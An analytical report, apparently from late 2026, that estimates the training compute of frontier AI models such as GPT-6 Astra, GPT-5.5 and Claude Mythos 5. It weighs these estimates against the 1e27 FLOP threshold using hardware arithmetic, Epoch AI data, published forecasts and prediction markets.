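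Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI rates its confidence in every entry. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of its estimate for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" entries and 31 for "speculative" ones. An estimate based on a vague but trustworthy statement, such as Brockman's, would normally count as "likely". That gives a range of 9.4e25 to 9.4e27 FLOP, but the hardware rules out most of it. At the measured 8-bit speed, 100,000 chips would reach the bottom of the range in 10 days and would need almost three years to reach the top. A range of 5e26 to 2e27 is more realistic. Epoch AI's figure is so close to 1e27 that Astra's true total is about as likely to be above that mark as below it.

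OpenAI may have passed 1e27 FLOP since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI made this version by training the same base model further, and the first version took 9.4e26 FLOP, another 6e25 FLOP would bring the total to 1e27, which is about four weeks of RL on 100,000 chips at a quarter of pre-training's efficiency.

### The other candidates

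For the other large models of 2026, the developers have said even less, and the outside estimates are mostly guesses by individuals.

| Model | Developer's statements | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's largest-ever run, on more than 100,000 GPUs | 9.4e26 FLOP |
| GPT-5.5 | No figure, but OpenAI's statement about Astra implies at most 100,000 GPUs | From a 16-day pre-training run to about 1.3e27 FLOP |
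| Claude Mythos 5 | No figure | About 1.3e27 FLOP |
| Latest Gemini and Grok models | No announcement of 1e27 FLOP or more | None above 9.4e26 FLOP in Epoch AI's database |

Estimates of GPT-5.5's training compute conflict. One commentator guessed that OpenAI pre-trained it in 16 days. On 100,000 GB200 chips, that would give between 1.4e26 and 2.8e26 FLOP, depending on the number format and utilisation. This is about as much as GPT-4.5. Nesov thinks GPT-5.5 may have reached about 1.3e27 FLOP, or that its base model would reach that level with further training for GPT-5.6.

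Nesov's general figure for 2026 models assumes 200,000 H100s running for three months. OpenAI can't have trained GPT-5.5 that way if Astra was its first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI could still have reached 1.3e27 FLOP with 100,000 Blackwell chips, in 75 days at 40% utilisation in 8-bit or 143 days at the measured speed. On 100,000 H100s in 8-bit, the run would have taken about six months at 40% utilisation or more than a year at the measured speed.

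Estimates of GPT-5.5's size vary too widely to show whether it reached 1e27 FLOP. If it is a compute-optimal mixture of experts with eight total parameters for every active one, Li's estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters implies 1.1e27 FLOP, while the 1.5 trillion that Benjamin and Lawrence calculated from the same test implies 2.5e25. The compute figures differ by a factor of more than forty because compute grows with the square of model size under this assumption.

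The lower estimate for GPT-5.5, a few times 1e26 FLOP, fits the other evidence better. If GPT-5.5 took 1.3e27 FLOP and Astra was a larger run, Epoch AI's figure for Astra must be at least a quarter too low, which is possible because the figure is rough. The lower estimate doesn't require that error, and it would also fit Nesov's own suspicion that GPT-5.5 is about the size of GPT-4.5 and may share its pre-training.

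Claude Mythos 5 is Nesov's main candidate for a run of 1.3e27 FLOP. He assumes that Anthropic pre-trained it on 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, either of which would draw about 300 megawatts. This hardware is a guess about what a company of Anthropic's size would have used. At the speed Nvidia measured for H100s, the total compute would be less than half as high.

Nesov also thinks Anthropic used at most four times as much pre-training compute for Mythos 5 as for Claude Opus 4. If so, a figure of 1.3e27 FLOP for Mythos 5 would require at least 3.3e26 FLOP for Opus 4, about as much as for GPT-4.5. Anthropic charges twice as much for input to Mythos 5 as to Opus 4.6. This is consistent with a fourfold increase, because four times the compute supports twice as many active parameters, but Anthropic could have doubled the price for other reasons.

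The seven largest entries in Epoch AI's database all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's absence is only weak evidence that its runs were smaller, because about half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. A large Gemini or Grok run could be missing for the same reason.

Google and xAI, now part of SpaceX, have enough computing power to train a model with 1e27 FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how much training the largest site could do in a month with 16-bit numbers. Twenty GPT-4-scale runs total 4.2e26 FLOP, so that site could complete 1e27 in about ten weeks. Lee expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to more than double this rate by the end of 2026, which would cut the time to about five weeks. Google gets its TPU chips through Broadcom, which shipped the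 equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 1e27 FLOP in two weeks, although some of them went to other TPU users. A company's capacity is a poor guide to the size of its actual runs, since OpenAI could have done a much larger run for GPT-5 than it did.

### Which option did OpenAI take?

Astra most resembles the forecast's first option, a new base model larger than GPT-4.5. Its knowledge cutoff is April 2026, compared with the end of September 2024 for GPT-5, so OpenAI either pre-trained a new base or continued training an old one on a lot of new text. A new base is more likely, because pre-training took months on OpenAI's largest cluster and continuing an old model probably wouldn't need that much compute. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement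 learning, and alignment".

If most of the 9.4e26 FLOP went to pre-training, and GPT-4.5 took 3e26 FLOP, the base model would be about 1.8 times the size of GPT-4.5 by the square-root rule. As an 8-to-1 mixture of experts, it would have about 1.1 trillion active parameters and 9 trillion in total. The price is compatible with a model of this size. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, eight and five times as much as for GPT-5. Nesov estimated that serving a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters would cost $0.79 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI could sell such a model at a profit even if chips cost several times what he assumed, but it could also be selling a smaller model at a high margin.

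OpenAI hasn't published how it split training between pre-training and RL. *GPT 6* reports that OpenAI paused RL on 14 August and resumed it on 28 August. If pre-training ended at the beginning of July after six months, about 50 days remained for RL before the release, or 22% of the training time. If pre-training ended at the end of July, RL had 19 days, or 8%. If RL used as many chips as pre-training at a quarter of the efficiency, it would account for 2% to 6% of the operations.

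These shares probably understate the role of RL. OpenAI could have fine-tuned Astra on solutions from earlier models that had been through long RL runs, as Microsoft did with MAI-Thinking-1, or started RL on early copies of the new base before pre-training ended. It has also had three months since the release to continue RL. Still, the timeline leaves little room for the even split that the forecasters slightly favoured for GPT-5. It also casts some doubt on Epoch AI's reasoning, though not on its prediction that total compute would grow. Epoch AI expected that growth because post-training would become too big to scale cheaply, but with Astra most of the growth seems to have come from pre-training.

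Astra's gains over OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were uneven. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, Astra scored 64.6% to Sol's 22.4%. On AutomationBench it scored 41.4% to 18.1%. The two models were close on GPQA, the set of science questions on which GPT-4.5 had scored 71.4%, with Astra at 96.0% and Sol at 94.6%. They were also close on the Intelligence Index, at 61.2 and 60.9. OpenAI changed the base model, the RL and the tasks at the same time, so it's unclear from these results how much the larger base contributed.

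GPT-5.5 would fit the middle option if Nesov is right that it is a heavily post-trained model of GPT-4.5's size. GPT-5 was closest to the third option, so OpenAI may have tried all three sizes of base model in just over a year, though the evidence on GPT-5.5 is too thin to be sure. Mythos 5's higher price suggests a larger base model than Opus 4.6's, but how its training compute was divided is unknown.

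### What changed after 2025

The most important change was in hardware. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI had too few working Blackwell racks to do RL on a model of GPT-4.5's size, and a model with several trillion parameters was slow and expensive to serve on older chips. By 2026, it had more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for one run. With the same number of chips and utilisation, moving from H100s to GB200s shortens a 1e27 FLOP run from more than nine months to less than four.

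Companies could also spare more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By Dean's count, Broadcom's third-quarter shipments alone equalled a fifth of the world's stock as of March 2025. Epoch AI found that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. A three-month run of 1e27 FLOP would take about a third of the chips at a company with a million H100-equivalents, whereas in early 2025 it would have taken half of OpenAI's.

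RL has probably also become cheaper relative to pre-training. Epoch AI measured how well chips run AI agents, which depends on their memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic. Over a year, the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of computing power became about 1.8 times as good at running agents. Generating RL rollouts is the same kind of work, and it occupied 84% of the chips in Microsoft's largest RL job. If generation became 1.8 times as efficient and nothing else changed, an RL operation that had cost four times as much as a pre-training one would cost about 2.5 times as much.

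RL methods also improved. Khatri and colleagues showed how to predict the result of a long run from its first half. Developers now often train specialist models in parallel and merge them by distillation. OpenAI hasn't said which of these methods it used for Astra.

### How the record compares with the trend

The record for training compute has recently grown more slowly than the long-term trend. Grok 4 held it in July 2025 with 5e26 FLOP, and Astra's estimate 14 months later is 1.9 times as high, a growth rate of about 1.7-fold a year. According to Our World in Data, the training compute of notable models has grown 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the record would have reached about 2.7e27 FLOP by September 2026. Runs without a public estimate could account for part of the shortfall.

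Two studies from spring 2025 projected how many models would exceed 1e27 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026. They assigned the largest model roughly 5% to 50% of each year's training compute, divided the rest among smaller models according to past patterns, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table shows the cumulative number of models above 1e27 FLOP.

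| By the end of | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2027 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2028 | 9 | 27 | 56 |

Epoch AI's database has no model above the threshold so far, which is below the median forecast for 2026 but within the range. Kumar and Manning published their forecast in the same month as *AI 2027* and took much of their growth rate from Dean's forecast, but they found less than a 5% chance of a 1e27 model by the end of 2025. They started from the compute of released models, whereas Dean asked how large a run the leading company could manage with its chips. Kumar and Manning's method had reproduced the number of models above lower thresholds in 2020 to 2023, but this was an easy test because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023.

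In a May 2025 study, Epoch AI projected the compute of the largest training run from three trends. In its median scenario, investment in the biggest cluster grows by a factor of about 3 a year, computing power per dollar by 1.3 and the length of a run by 1.13, so the largest run's compute grows about 4.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expected the first model above 1e27 FLOP in early 2026, one year after Grok-3 became the first above 1e26 in February 2025. It projected more than 100 models above 1e27 by 2030. The study counts only distinct pre-training runs, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would count as one model if they share a base model.

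Epoch AI also gave a conservative scenario, in which companies finish the clusters under construction and then stop increasing their investment. In that scenario, 61 models pass the lower threshold of 1e26 FLOP by 2030, compared with 235 in the median scenario and 528 in an aggressive one with a trillion-dollar cluster. Spending in 2026 was still growing at about the median scenario's rate or faster, so growth in the largest run slowed more because of how companies divided their compute than because investment stopped growing.

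### Bets on the threshold

In Manifold's prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* (2025), traders gave a 28% chance to the *AI 2027* scenario's prediction of a public model with 1e27 FLOP by the end of 2025. As 2025 was ending, the market's creator planned to research whether such a model was already public and asked traders for evidence.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) poses a second question, open until 1 June 2027, about whether either kind of organisation will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP. The question resolves on the developer's statement or, if there is none, on Epoch AI's estimate, however uncertain Epoch AI considers it. Astra doesn't qualify at Epoch AI's current estimate of 9.4e26 FLOP. If Epoch AI raised that estimate by 7%, the question would resolve as "yes"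 for the United States, with effect from Astra's release date. A small change in an assumption about utilisation or training time could therefore change the outcome.

A new model could make such a revision irrelevant. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. If they are GB200 chips and run for 90 days at the measured 8-bit speed, they would perform 3.3e27 FLOP. Nesov expects runs of about 6e27 FLOP in 2027. Lee projects that by the end of that year, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin could do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month. At that rate, 1e27 FLOP would take less than a week.
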